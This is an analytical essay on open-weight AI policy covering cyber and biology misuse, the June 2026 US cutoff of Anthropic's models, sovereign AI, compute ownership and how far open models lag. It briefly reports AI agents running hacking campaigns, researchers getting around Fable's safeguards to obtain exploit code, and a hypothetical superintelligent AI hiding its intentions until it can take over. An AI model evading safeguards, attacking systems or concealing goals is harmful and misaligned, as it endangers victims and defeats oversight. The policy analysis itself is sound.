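Woodward and Rogoyski, writing in August, were more optimistic about well-run systems. They said AI-run campaigns had so far exploited familiar weaknesses such as unpatched software and default passwords, and thought AI did not yet give attackers access to systems whose basic security was sound. The telecoms attack fits their account, since the agent reported reaching millions of patient records through a database that still had its default password. The Firefox result fits less well, because the attack worked against people who had installed every available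 update.

The October wave of newly disclosed flaws and hacks, which some called "Black October", also led Nathan Lambert, a defender of open models, to reconsider his claim a few weeks earlier that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had been open from April. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by this claim but is nervous about it. He now expects expensive changes in how the industry maintains software, and points out that finding a flaw is only one step towards doing harm. More than a month after GLM-5.3's release, the disruption was serious but public infrastructure had not collapsed. That counts against the most alarming predictions, but the period is too short to show that defenders are winning. The outcome probably differs between a browser maker that ships updates every week and a hospital that has never changed its passwords.

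### Why biology may be different

Amodei's strongest reply to the industry letter concerns biology. He worries that capable models may let people use widely available materials to quickly turn pandemic-level viruses into weapons. Defence would take years even in the best case, as it did under Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed up Covid-19 vaccines. No one can update human immune systems overnight the way a software company can send a fix to every user. Giving defenders the same model might help them design a vaccine faster, but they would still have to test it, manufacture it and get it to billions of people.

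Alexander is less alarmed because most bioterrorists are incompetent. He notes that in Wikipedia's list of bioterrorism events, the median incident without state involvement killed no one. Anthrax, ricin and botulinum, the classic agents, don't scale to mass killing. But these attackers had no expert adviser, and a future model might supply that expertise. Giving advice also takes very little computing, so a chip shortage would not limit an attacker as it might limit someone running thousands of hacking agents.

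Petropoulos and colleagues propose defending the physical steps instead, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA more rigorously. Such defences could stop an attacker whatever model they used. They make release safer, but they do not depend on wide access to open weights, so they do not support the claim that release itself favours defenders. That claim is plausible for software, at least once developers learn to deliver fixes faster, but the letter gives no comparable mechanism for biology. Amodei treats his own fear as something for testing to settle, and he mentions research by Anthropic and AE Studio on training models in separable modules as one possible way to make open weights safer.

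### Waiting for a small disaster

Alexander doesn't press for a ban on open weights now because he thinks voters and governments resist making sacrifices to prevent a threat but react strongly once it has hurt someone. He argues that early action is worth the political effort only if the first visible harm would come too late for governments to respond. He thinks this is true of a superintelligent AI that plans to take over, since it would hide its intentions until it was ready. With hacking, he expects criminals to do billions of dollars of damage and governments to then ban open weights. He expects a similar warning even in bioterrorism, because AI will make attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so an anthrax campaign that would have killed one person would kill two and the government would panic.

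The strongest objection Alexander raises to his own argument is that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI progress so fast, that nobody may attempt an attack during the interval between those two levels. Suppose, for illustration, that attempts come at random, once every two years on average, and the interval lasts one year. The chance of no attempt, and so no warning, is e^(−0.5), or about 61%. If AI raises the rate to four attempts a year, the chance falls to e^(−4), or about 2%. Alexander thinks attacks will become more frequent as they become more deadly, and that hacking alone should get people's attention anyway.

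Open releases are also irreversible. A ban after the first disaster would stop later releases, but models already published would remain available, and better fine-tuning might make them more dangerous over time. Governments would also need to know that an open model was responsible. Malbear could identify the DeepSeek model because it had the attacker's transcripts, and a more careful operator would have left none. Özcan and colleagues warned in 2025 that waiting for clear evidence of harm could be a costly mistake. Petropoulos and colleagues think a single major misuse could end openness, which gives supporters of open weights their own reason to want precautions.

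Alexander's theory is now being partly tested. Cimpanu (2026) reports in *AI-powered campaign steals 50k secrets from 400 orgs* that hackers took more than 50,000 passwords, keys and similar secrets from over 400 organizations, and that the American cybersecurity agency CISA was investigating AI hacks at federal agencies. If Alexander is right, harms like these should soon produce much stronger demands for restrictions.

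### Who controls access

Keeping a dangerous model closed reduces the number of people who can misuse it and gives more control to those who decide on access. Events in June 2026 showed both effects. According to the Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*, Amazon told White House officials on 12 June about a way around Fable's safeguards. The White House then placed export controls on Fable and Mythos that covered all foreign nationals, and Anthropic had to withdraw both models entirely. From a safety point of view, this was an advantage of closed models, because open weights can't be recalled. Woodward and Rogoyski stress that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning or any contractual remedy. The Stimson Center adds that restrictions on access also deserve scrutiny if governments can use risk measures as political leverage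 over companies.

Mandatory testing would let whoever sets and runs the tests, rather than the company, decide whether a model is released. That could limit companies' power if the criteria were public and applied equally to closed models. It could also let a government block a model for other reasons and call it unsafe. Leaving the judgement to developers also has a weakness, as Petropoulos and colleagues show with OpenAI's gpt-oss. OpenAI trained a version to perform malicious tasks, concluded that it was no more dangerous than existing models, and released gpt-oss. If every developer reasons this way, each release raises the level of danger that the next developer can treat as normal.

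Restrictions may also fail to last. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, reads a June warning from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, as an admission that nobody can still confine powerful hacking tools to benign users. By Barry's estimate in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, withholding a closed model currently gives defenders about half a year. That is enough time to fix thousands of flaws in cybersecurity, but it achieves little in biology, where defences take years. A restriction there would have to last much longer, and a few companies or governments would control access throughout.

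## The case for national control through open models

On 12 June 2026, the US government placed export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that covered even foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models for everyone. Europeans had long discussed an American "kill switch" as a hypothetical danger. Governments that relied on American AI now knew that Washington could cut them off without warning, and many concluded that they needed AI that no foreign state could withdraw.

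The government cited national security but gave no details in its letter, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The order followed a warning from Amazon, whose researchers had prompted Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them, according to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic objected that weaker models could do the same, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, which the order did not cover. It accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a transparent legal process based on technical facts. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, but it still trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, though the filter also refuses harmless coding requests more often.

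The government let some US organizations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable returned the next day. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* reports that OpenAI had meanwhile limited GPT-5.6 to a small set of approved customers at the government's request.

Allied governments reacted angrily. At the G7 summit on 17 June, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, welcomed Washington's recognition that frontier models could be dangerous but called its response "strictly nationalist". He promised more money for French AI in case cooperation failed, according to Newsday (2026). Henna Virkkunen, who oversees technology sovereignty at the European Commission, called the cutoff "another wake-up call", though Euronews (2026) reported that European governments disagreed on how much they would pay to reduce their dependence.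 Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* quotes Jacob Helberg, the US undersecretary of state for economic affairs, calling digital sovereignty "backward and counterproductive".

### What sovereignty means

Digital sovereignty is the ability of a state or community to decide how to build, run and govern the digital systems it relies on, and to keep them running if a supplier withdraws. *Visions of Sovereign AI* (Mulani, 2026) separates autonomy (control over AI capabilities) from resilience (the ability to sustain them through shocks). A country can have one without the other. A ministry that rents an American model under strict data protection terms has some autonomy, but it would have had no resilience against the June order.

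On the strictest view, a sovereign country owns every part of its AI stack, from the power plants and chips to the data and the model. No country meets this standard. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, points out that even the United States relies on chips and chipmaking equipment from abroad. *Sovereign AI* (Singh and Sengupta, 2025) therefore treats sovereignty as a continuum. It recommends "managed interdependence", in which a government picks the parts of the stack it most needs to control and accepts dependence for the rest. *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach.

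However, control is hard to observe. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the AI supply chain into 137 elements. It links Swiss companies to nine of them but finds only one on Swiss territory, while Vietnamese companies hold one and Vietnam hosts four. The location of a company's headquarters or factory does not show that the government could direct what happens there. A local data centre can be equally misleading. *Sovereign AI promises independence, but often deepens reliance on US vendors* (Chang, 2026) describes a Stanford study of "sovereign" products from Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI. The researchers concluded that the products often give countries more control over location and jurisdiction but not over the underlying technology.

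CNAS finds that, for models alone, most countries have the more modest aim of running, modifying and governing a model at home without depending on a foreign company's service or licensing terms. Open weights suit this aim well.

### A sovereignty index

Singh and Sengupta turn the continuum into a number. They score a country from 0 to 1 on data (D), compute (C), control over models (M) and "normative alignment" (N), which is how well its AI reflects local languages and values. The index is a weighted average:

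S = w₁D + w₂C + w₃M + w₄N

Each goal's weight reflects the government's priorities, and the weights add up to 1. Singh and Sengupta suggest that ministries, academics and civil society could set them by comparing the goals in pairs.

Each score rises with spending, but each extra unit adds less. The data score is D = 1 − e^(−ax), where x is spending and a measures how effectively the country turns money into capacity. If a is 1, the first unit of spending raises the score from 0 to 0.63, and the second raises it to 0.86. The model control score follows the same curve but gets a bonus of θ × D × C, up to a maximum score of 1, where C is the compute score and θ sets the size of the bonus. The bonus is included because data and compute are more useful for building models when a country has both.

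Suppose a country scores 0.6 on data, 0.5 on compute and 0.7 on alignment. Its spending on models adds 0.3 to its model control score, and θ is 0.4, so that score is 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.42. With equal weights, the index is (0.6 + 0.5 + 0.42 + 0.7) / 4, or about 0.56.

If the country loses all its compute, the bonus disappears, model control falls to 0.3, and the index falls to 0.40. The country still appears to have most of its sovereignty, yet it cannot run a single model. An average lets strength in one area make up for weakness in another, but an AI service needs all its layers at once. Under the formula, a country with no compute can even reach nearly full model control by spending on models alone, although Singh and Sengupta write that this control is hard to achieve if data or compute lags.

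The index also leaves out who can take an input away. Singh and Sengupta handle that risk separately, by asking how open a country should be to foreign technology and partners, on a scale from 0 to 1. Openness brings benefits that taper off and a cost of exposure that grows steadily. In their model, the best level is

O* = (1 − α)g / (λp) − 1/k

where α is the priority given to sovereignty, g and k describe the benefits of openness, p is the cost of exposure and λ is the government's sensitivity to it. If α is 0.5, g is 1, k is 5 and λp is 0.8, the best level is about 0.43. If an event like the June cutoff persuades the government that exposure is twice as costly, it falls to 0.11.

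The model treats openness as a single quantity, which is the only reason this seems to support a retreat from foreign technology in general. A subscription to Fable and a stored copy of Kimi K3 both count as openness, but a foreign government can end only the subscription overnight. If a government measured the two separately, a greater risk of cutoffs would be a reason to rely less on subscriptions and more on downloaded models.

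### Why dependent states would hold open models

The case for national control through open models begins with the claim that AI is becoming essential. Woodward and Rogoyski, of the University of Surrey, focus on cyber defence. In July 2025, Google's Big Sleep agent found a critical flaw, previously known only to attackers, in the widely used SQLite database software in time for developers to fix it. A country is vulnerable if its attackers have such tools and its defenders don't. There is also an economic cost, since businesses that had built Fable into their work had to stop mid-task in June. Woodward and Rogoyski describe the security risk as prospective, however, because most break-ins exploit basic failings.

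The second premise is that a foreign government can revoke access. Lawyers described the June order as the first use of export controls to restrict access to a running model, rather than chip shipments or transfers of weights. Customers who used the models through large cloud platforms also lost access, because the legal duty fell on Anthropic. A better contract with Anthropic would not have helped, since the company had to obey the order. China could also restrict its companies' future models.

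Third, nobody can revoke weights that a country has already downloaded. But a government also needs chips to run them, and these will probably be foreign. Chips that the country already owns should keep working after an export ban, so losing a chip supplier would hurt more gradually than losing access to a closed model, which hurts at once.

The argument also assumes that most states can't build a frontier model of their own. Woodward and Rogoyski cite estimates that the cost of a frontier model's final training run has grown 3.5-fold a year since 2020 and will pass $1 billion by 2027. A cluster of 100,000 AI chips costs $3–5 billion. But the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance halves about every eight months, so a determined state can always build a model as good as last year's, though it may be worse than an open model the state could download for free.

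If all four premises hold, a dependent state has good reason to keep an open model as a fallback, but not necessarily to stop using closed ones. Woodward and Rogoyski call a trailing capability "a floor, not parity". Such a model can sort security logs, review code and decide which fixes to install first, but it may not be enough against attackers who have a better one.

### Woodward and Rogoyski's strategy

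Woodward and Rogoyski would combine several partial remedies. They want governments to negotiate guarantees of access to frontier models, run other models at home, share computing with neighbours and train people who can operate it all. They give rough costs for what a state without frontier capability can realistically buy:

| What the state buys | Rough cost | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
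| Domestic computing to run open or licensed models for government and critical infrastructure | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | A foreign supplier withdrawing its model |
| National control of data, with legal powers to audit AI systems | Modest, mainly legal and institutional | Foreign access to sensitive data |
| Open models fine-tuned for national languages and priorities | Under $10 million per model | Companies neglecting local needs |
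| Independent testing and skilled staff | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Being unable to judge or use the technology |

Proponents recommend that important organizations use at least two suppliers, preferably from different frontier countries, and keep one open-weight model as a fallback. Operators of security-critical systems should regularly practise switching to it. The government should store the weights itself and own enough computing power to run them, because a foreign hosting company can close its service as easily as Anthropic closed Fable. A country with this fallback would still have AI after another cutoff, though a weaker model.

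They also warn against neglecting ordinary security for any of this. For a country with little money, a pound spent protecting critical infrastructure almost certainly buys more safety today than one spent training models.

Britain shows the limits of spending. It has committed £2 billion to public computing, and its AI Security Institute is among the leading testers of frontier models. But its Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, while a single frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. British users lost access to Fable like everyone else. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that Britain's remaining exposure is mainly diplomatic, because it cannot by itself buy guaranteed access to American models.

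Woodward and Rogoyski argue that politics also threatens the open-weight fallback. In July, Washington was reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open models, including the strongest available. If the United States starts regulating which foreign models its allies may use, one government could control a country's access to both its main model and its backup. A ban could not delete copies that a government already holds, but Washington has other forms of leverage. The United Arab Emirates, for example, accepted limits on its cooperation with China in return for American chips and a partnership on AI. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to store weights while they can lawfully get them, and not to assume that any particular model will stay available. Stored weights also become outdated, so a country still depends on someone to publish the next version.

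### What a 19-day cutoff proves

One objection is that the cutoff lasted less than three weeks and may never happen again. American AI companies earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, so the US government has a strong commercial reason not to repeat it. Anthropic also kept all its other models running, so customers could fall back on Claude Opus 4.8. The best Chinese open models roughly matched Opus 4.8 at the time, so an open model would have added little protection in June.

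Woodward and Rogoyski reply that governments tend to reuse a power once they have shown that it works. They cite reports that other leading developers have accepted government approval of customers for their most advanced systems. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable model is back*, adds that customers learned from even a brief cutoff not to rely on American frontier models for anything essential. Distrust can also last long after its cause is gone. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes*, compares the episode with Edward Snowden's 2013 leaks about American surveillance, which Kerry dealt with as acting commerce secretary. The Obama administration made sweeping reforms, but the EU's highest court later struck down two agreements on transferring data to the United States.

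Whether a fallback is worth buying depends on how bad the next cutoff might be. Suppose a long cutoff of all American models would cost a country $3 billion, has a 5% chance of happening each year, and would do half as much damage if the country had a fallback. The fallback is then worth 0.05 × 0.5 × $3 billion, or $75 million a year, which could justify the domestic computing that Woodward and Rogoyski propose. If the worst likely event is another brief loss of one company's best models, costing $100 million, the fallback is worth only $2.5 million a year under the same assumptions. The June cutoff was of this second kind. It showed that the American government is able and willing to cut off access, but a large investment in a fallback has to be justified by the risk of a worse cutoff.

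### Negotiating access instead

A promise from Washington would cost far less than a national computing programme and, unlike a stockpile of open weights, would cover frontier models. Days after the cutoff, G7 leaders began working towards a similar arrangement, exploring ways to share advanced models through "trusted partners", according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026). In *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron, President of the Republic* (2026), Macron announced plans for a group of democracies to set common standards, with a ministerial meeting in September. Woodward and Rogoyski want any guarantee to include published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation, exemptions for allies and a remedy if the supplier breaks the terms.

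A promise of access is hard to trust. Woodward and Rogoyski compare frontier AI with GPS, the satellite navigation system. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington. Russia and China also invested in theirs, and together the three spent tens of billions of dollars. Access may also come with conditions, as it did for the Emirates, and countries differ in what they can offer in return. The Netherlands has ASML, the leading maker of the machines that print advanced chips, and Taiwan has TSMC, the dominant chip manufacturer, but most countries have nothing comparable.

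Countries are therefore better off combining negotiation with open models than choosing between them. A negotiated guarantee gives a country access to frontier models while relations are good, and stored open weights limit the damage if relations break down. A country with a usable fallback can probably also negotiate better terms, because it has less to lose by refusing an offer.

### What governments are buying

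Kerry wrote in July that some 46 countries were putting public money into about 135 sovereign AI projects. He gave no source, but the figures are close to early counts for the Sovereign AI Index, a CNAS database of government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China. Its April edition had 139 projects in 56 jurisdictions, according to *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*. CNAS's August update, *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026), raised the total to 184 projects in 67 countries.

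This growth began before the June cutoff. The August figures run only to the end of June, and governments launched more projects in the second half of 2025 (51) than in the first half of 2026 (41). But fear of American restrictions also predates the cutoff. In February, CNAS (2026) described countries that were already hedging against the possibility that Washington would change the rules or restrict access.

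Investment is also less evenly spread across countries than the projects are. The United Arab Emirates and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of the investment that governments have disclosed, and outside the ten biggest spenders a country's total rarely exceeds a few hundred million dollars. These figures combine money already spent with announced spending that may never happen.

Most of the projects build computing infrastructure, and only 32% involve models. Of the 25 model projects that disclose which existing model they started from, 14 used Meta's Llama. Another 21 projects train models from scratch, more than double the number at the end of 2024, partly because governments fear losing access to foreign suppliers. All of these models are far behind the frontier, but some are good enough for their purpose. For example, the Swiss canton of Ticino fine-tuned Apertus, a model that Switzerland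 trained from scratch, to translate confidential documents, and the fine-tuned version does this better than Meta's Llama Scout.

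## The case that openness leaves power with the owners of compute and capital

A fourth view of open weights is that whoever owns the chips, data centres and capital keeps the power, even if the best models are free. Governments' preference for building computing infrastructure fits this view. David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker (president of the encrypted messaging service Signal) and Sarah Myers West made the best-known version of the argument in *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (Nature, 2024).

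They accept that open releases have benefits, since outsiders can inspect, reuse and build on a model. But they reject the comparison with open-source software, which anyone with a laptop can run and improve. An AI system also needs a great deal of computing, large datasets, skilled staff and specialized development tools. Their 2023 working paper, quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2023), describes the resources AI needs as "currently pooled in the hands of a few large tech companies". Publishing weights does not change who supplies these resources. Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026), in *Open AI in the Wild*, summarize the conclusion that even a "maximally open" release does not democratize research and development, because researchers still need computing on the scale of a data centre.

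Widder and colleagues argue that openness alone does not spread power, and that large companies can use openness, and talk of openness, to gain more power. The evidence for these two claims is not equally strong.

### What it costs to run a large model

A model runs at a useful speed only if its weights fit in the memory of the chips that run it. At four bits per weight, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights take up 1.4 terabytes. Nvidia's H200, a common AI chip, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone fill ten of them and leave almost no working memory. K3 sends each token through only 16 of its 896 "experts", which are separate blocks of weights. This saves a lot of calculation but no memory, because the next token may need different experts.

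The published weights are slightly larger, at 1.56 terabytes, and would fill more than eleven H200s. These chips usually come in machines of eight, so the practical minimum is two machines. One user who ran K3 on 16 H200s posted the results on Moonshot AI's page on Hugging Face. The system produced 16.8 tokens per second with a single request and about 147 per second in total with 54 requests at once.

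Woodward and Rogoyski's estimate of $3–5 billion for a cluster of 100,000 chips works out to $30,000–50,000 per chip. At that price, 16 chips cost $480,000–800,000, and the 64 that Moonshot AI recommends for a production service cost $1.9–3.2 million. A large company or a ministry can afford this, but most schools, small firms and individuals can't.

Owning the hardware may also be an expensive way to use K3. At 147 tokens per second, the 16 chips would produce about 4.6 billion tokens in a year, which Moonshot would sell for about $70,000. Even at the lower price, the chips would take seven years to pay for themselves, before electricity and staff. This somewhat overstates the problem, because it ignores the value of processing input tokens, newer chips are faster, and the system's output was still rising at 54 requests. But large hosts still have an advantage. The same machines did almost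 nine times as much work with 54 requests as with one, which made each token much cheaper. A host with thousands of customers can keep its chips busy all day, while a hospital with a few dozen users usually can't.

Small models avoid most of these costs. A model with 8 billion parameters takes up 4 gigabytes at four bits per weight, which fits in the memory of an ordinary laptop. According to *State of Open Models in 2026*, by the analyst firm theCUBE Research, models with fewer than a billion parameters account for 83% of downloads of models whose size is known. Models with more than 70 billion parameters accounted for only 3% of downloads in the first seven months of 2026. Much of what people do with open models therefore needs no data centre, although many of these small models cannot replace K3.

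### Who has the compute

CNAS estimates that the United States and China have 90% of the computing power needed to develop and run frontier AI. In *AI Compute Sovereignty*, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025) consider which country's companies own the data centres and which country's companies supplied the chips, as well as how much AI compute a country has on its territory. They studied nine public cloud providers that together hold about 70% of the world market.

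ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that the providers had 225 cloud regions, or clusters of connected data centres, and that 132 of these had AI chips. Those 132 were in 33 countries, 24 of which had infrastructure for training models, so roughly five countries in six had none of these providers' AI chips within their borders. The study leaves out private data centres and government supercomputers, so some countries have more compute than it shows. Governments' own projects often depend on foreign companies too. Woodward and Rogoyski cite CNAS figures showing that about 70% of sovereign AI projects have a foreign partner, and that four-fifths of those partners are American.

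China has far less compute than the United States. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied one of China's largest AI sites for Epoch AI. They counted the cooling units on each building in satellite images, then used the counts to estimate how much power the building could use and how many Huawei chips it held. They put the site's capacity at the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. The central estimate is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world, and even the top of the range is about an eighth.

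The gap between individual sites may grow. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, less than double its present capacity. The record for the world's largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI.

K3 is evidence both for and against the sceptics. Moonshot built a model close to the frontier in a country with much less compute, so compute does not fully determine who can make a good model. But Moonshot lacked the capacity to serve everyone who wanted K3, and companies with more chips met some of that demand.

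Control of compute is also concentrated among companies, though less than one might expect. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and Meta about a tenth. But OpenAI used only 10–15% of the compute then in operation, and the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. The rest had many other uses, including running open models.

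That spare capacity may not last. In a simple illustration from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple it every year while the world total triples. Their share grows by a third each year and passes 80% within five years. By May 2026, the price of renting AI chips had already risen by about 30% that year, probably partly because of the two companies' demand. Anthropic had agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for xAI's entire Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2.

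A shortage of chips affects users of open models too, even though the models themselves are free. Anyone who rents chips to run K3 has to bid against Anthropic and OpenAI, which can afford to pay more because they earn more from each token.

### Who can afford to train, adapt and maintain models

Training a frontier model, the most expensive step, already costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Woodward and Rogoyski cite estimates that chips account for roughly half to two-thirds of a model's development cost, and research staff for most of the rest.

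Private investors put $285.9 billion into AI in the United States in 2025, 23 times the $12.4 billion invested in China, according to Stanford AI Index figures cited in CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S. on investment and influence*. The real gap is smaller because China also invests through state funds. Most other countries have no comparable source of money, public or private. Sovereign AI has spread to poorer countries such as Nepal, Ghana and Paraguay, but 40% of the countries in the CNAS (2026) index back only one project.

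Suppose a country outside the ten biggest spenders has $300 million for AI. At $30,000–50,000 per chip, that buys 6,000–10,000 chips, which is less than 2% of the roughly 550,000 in Colossus 2 and far too few to keep up with the leading labs. But Moonshot recommends 64 chips per installation of K3, so the country could run at least 90 copies, which could serve a whole government. Most countries therefore lack the capital to train frontier models but can afford to run them.

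Adapting an existing model is much cheaper, but a team that wants to keep up has to pay to repeat the work whenever a better base model appears.

Skills are scarce even in rich countries, as the reliance on outside partners in Menlo's survey suggests. The user who ran K3 on H200s also had to solve several problems that would have stopped a beginner. The first program they tried had a memory bug that kept K3 from running on those chips, and the second worked only after they changed the network and file settings.

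However, skilled people can move more easily than data centres. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in 2025 alone. These figures don't show where they are going instead, and most of those already in the United States may stay. But the decline suggests that America's advantage in skills is less secure than its advantage in chips.

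### How open releases can help large companies

Widder and colleagues' second claim draws on the history of AI development software. Meta created PyTorch and Google created TensorFlow, the two best-known free toolkits for building models. Many developers learned to work in ways that suited the companies' own systems. Meta and Google could then hire people who already knew their tools and use improvements that outsiders had made for free.

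Chipmakers now have a similar reason to support open models, because a free model that runs well on a company's chips advertises those chips. Nvidia and AMD each published more than 200 new model repositories in the first seven months of 2026, more than any other organization, according to theCUBE Research. TheCUBE Research warns that a customer who escapes a closed model may still end up tied to one chipmaker's software. K3 uses a number format that Nvidia's newest chips handle directly, but the older H200s have to convert it, which slows them down.

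Still, Moonshot AI's K3 doesn't tie its users to Nvidia. The instructions for running it with vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, also cover AMD's chips and link to a version for Huawei's. Developers of open models can lose influence too, as Google, Meta and OpenAI did when their share of downloads collapsed. Hugging Face now hosts more than 151,000 repositories derived from Alibaba's Qwen models, 4.7 times as many as from Meta's Llama. Open releases therefore seem more likely to strengthen companies that sell chips and cloud services, which every model needs, than companies that publish models, which users can replace.

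The models people download have also become less open. Longpre and colleagues found that the share of downloads going to models with available training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025. This supports Widder and colleagues' complaint that companies take credit for openness while withholding much of what matters.

### Competing hosts, better small models and local control

Supporters of open weights can reply that most people don't need to own chips, because they can choose among competing hosts, including smaller companies. Northflank, for example, offers to deploy K3 on a customer's own machines or on rented ones. This is a good answer to concerns about the power of hosts, but a weaker one to concerns about their suppliers. Ten competing hosts may all buy Nvidia's chips or rent from the same few clouds, and a rise in chip prices affects them all.

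The second reply is that small models keep improving. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that developers could now spend less than $10 million to reproduce a model that cost tens of millions to train in 2023. Community software also compresses models so that they run on ordinary computers. As a result, people without a data centre can do more each year. But frontier models are improving too, so the gap between them and the models everyone can run may not narrow. A clinic that wants to summarize its notes needs only a model that is good enough for the task, but a country trying to defend itself against an attacker with a better model has more reason to worry about the gap.

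The third reply is that people value control even when they can't match the big labs. Lee and colleagues analysed 134 posts and their comments, written between March 2023 and January 2025, on r/LocalLLaMA, a forum for people who run open models on their own machines. Some members were purists who refused to call a model open source unless its developer had met strict standards, such as publishing the training data. Others were pragmatists who welcomed any release they could use. Members valued privacy, reliability and freedom from a provider's restrictions, although they complained about a steep learning curve and weaker performance. The study shows that some people consider control worth the trouble even though they don't expect to equal OpenAI, but it can't show how many, because the members are enthusiasts who chose to run models themselves.

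Part of the disagreement is about what to compare open weights with. Widder and colleagues compare a world with open models to one in which power over AI is widely shared, and find that it falls far short. Supporters compare it to a world with the same owners of chips and capital but only closed models, where customers would depend on a few labs for models and a few suppliers for computing. Open weights remove the dependence on the labs but not on the suppliers. The gain in power is real for anyone who can get chips, but much smaller for those who can't.

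Seger and colleagues distinguish four senses of democratization, including use and development. Supporters are right that open weights democratize use, because more companies can offer a model and users can keep one that its developer would prefer to withdraw. They are also right that open weights let many more people take part in development by adapting models. But the sceptics are right that few can train a frontier model, and that people who adapt K3 still depend on those few for its successor.

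The sceptics have the better case on profits. Customers who switch to open models save money, but the owners of chips and data centres get paid whichever model runs, and an open release does not redistribute their earnings. The sceptics are mostly right about governance too. An organization with its own copy of K3 can decide how to use that copy, but it has no say in what Moonshot builds next or who gets scarce chips. Changing that would take measures aimed directly at compute and capital, such as competition law, taxation or publicly funded computing like Konwinski's research commons. Governments could adopt any of these without restricting open weights.

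## How far open models lag and what the lag means for power

The owners of compute can usually build the strongest models first, but the power this gives them depends on how long they stay ahead. By most measures, the best open models of 2026 could do what the best closed ones had done two to ten months earlier. The range is wide because people use different tests and rules for deciding when one model has matched another. None of the estimates covers models that companies have not released.

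### Counting the months

The basic method for measuring the lag is to take an open model's score on a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks), find the first closed model that scored at least as high, and count the time between the two releases. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that rates models from different years on one scale. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when Moonshot published its weights in July. In November, Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1 after 64 days. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind when its weights came out on 1 December.

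A lag measured this way grows by a day every day until a better open model appears, so by 3 December K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. It scored 337, and the closed leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

The measured lag depends a lot on the choice of index. Epoch AI gives K3 157.3 points on its Epoch Capabilities Index. The first closed model to reach that level was GPT-5.4 Pro, which OpenAI released 144 days before K3's weights came out. That lag is seven weeks longer than the one on Raschka's index.

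The pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, prefers Epoch AI's index because it relies less on weights that someone has chosen by hand. Epoch AI treats each benchmark rather like an exam question. A model with capability c should score

1 / (1 + e^(−s(c − d)))

on a benchmark with difficulty d, where s describes how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI looks for the values that best fit all its scores together, which lets it compare models that took different tests.

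All these lags measure the age of the closed model that an open one has matched. Anyone preparing for a dangerous capability needs to know how long open models will take to match today's best closed model, which can be a shorter or longer time. Using data from METR, a group that rates tasks by how long they take a skilled person, Mozilla estimates that the length of task open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, against 5.5 months for closed ones, and that closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long. At those rates, closed models took about 4.4 months to make that gain, but open models will need only about 3.1.

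### Why the estimates disagree

The lag varies by skill as well as by index. Some of the figures below come from the summaries in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

| Measure | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general index | Average, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, general index | Average, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla, length of tasks | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
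| Nine public benchmarks | Spring 2026 | 4–6 months |
| Barry, cyber index | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI, reasoning about furniture assembly | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Eight private benchmarks | Spring 2026 | 8–10 months |

Epoch AI's estimate of a four-month lag is generous to open models. For each day, Epoch AI took the best open model available and found the most recent leading closed model that was not significantly better. To allow for uncertainty, it recalculated the scores many times from random samples of its benchmark results, and counted a match if the open model came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. Epoch AI says the lag would have been six months if it had required the open model's central estimate to be higher than the closed model's.

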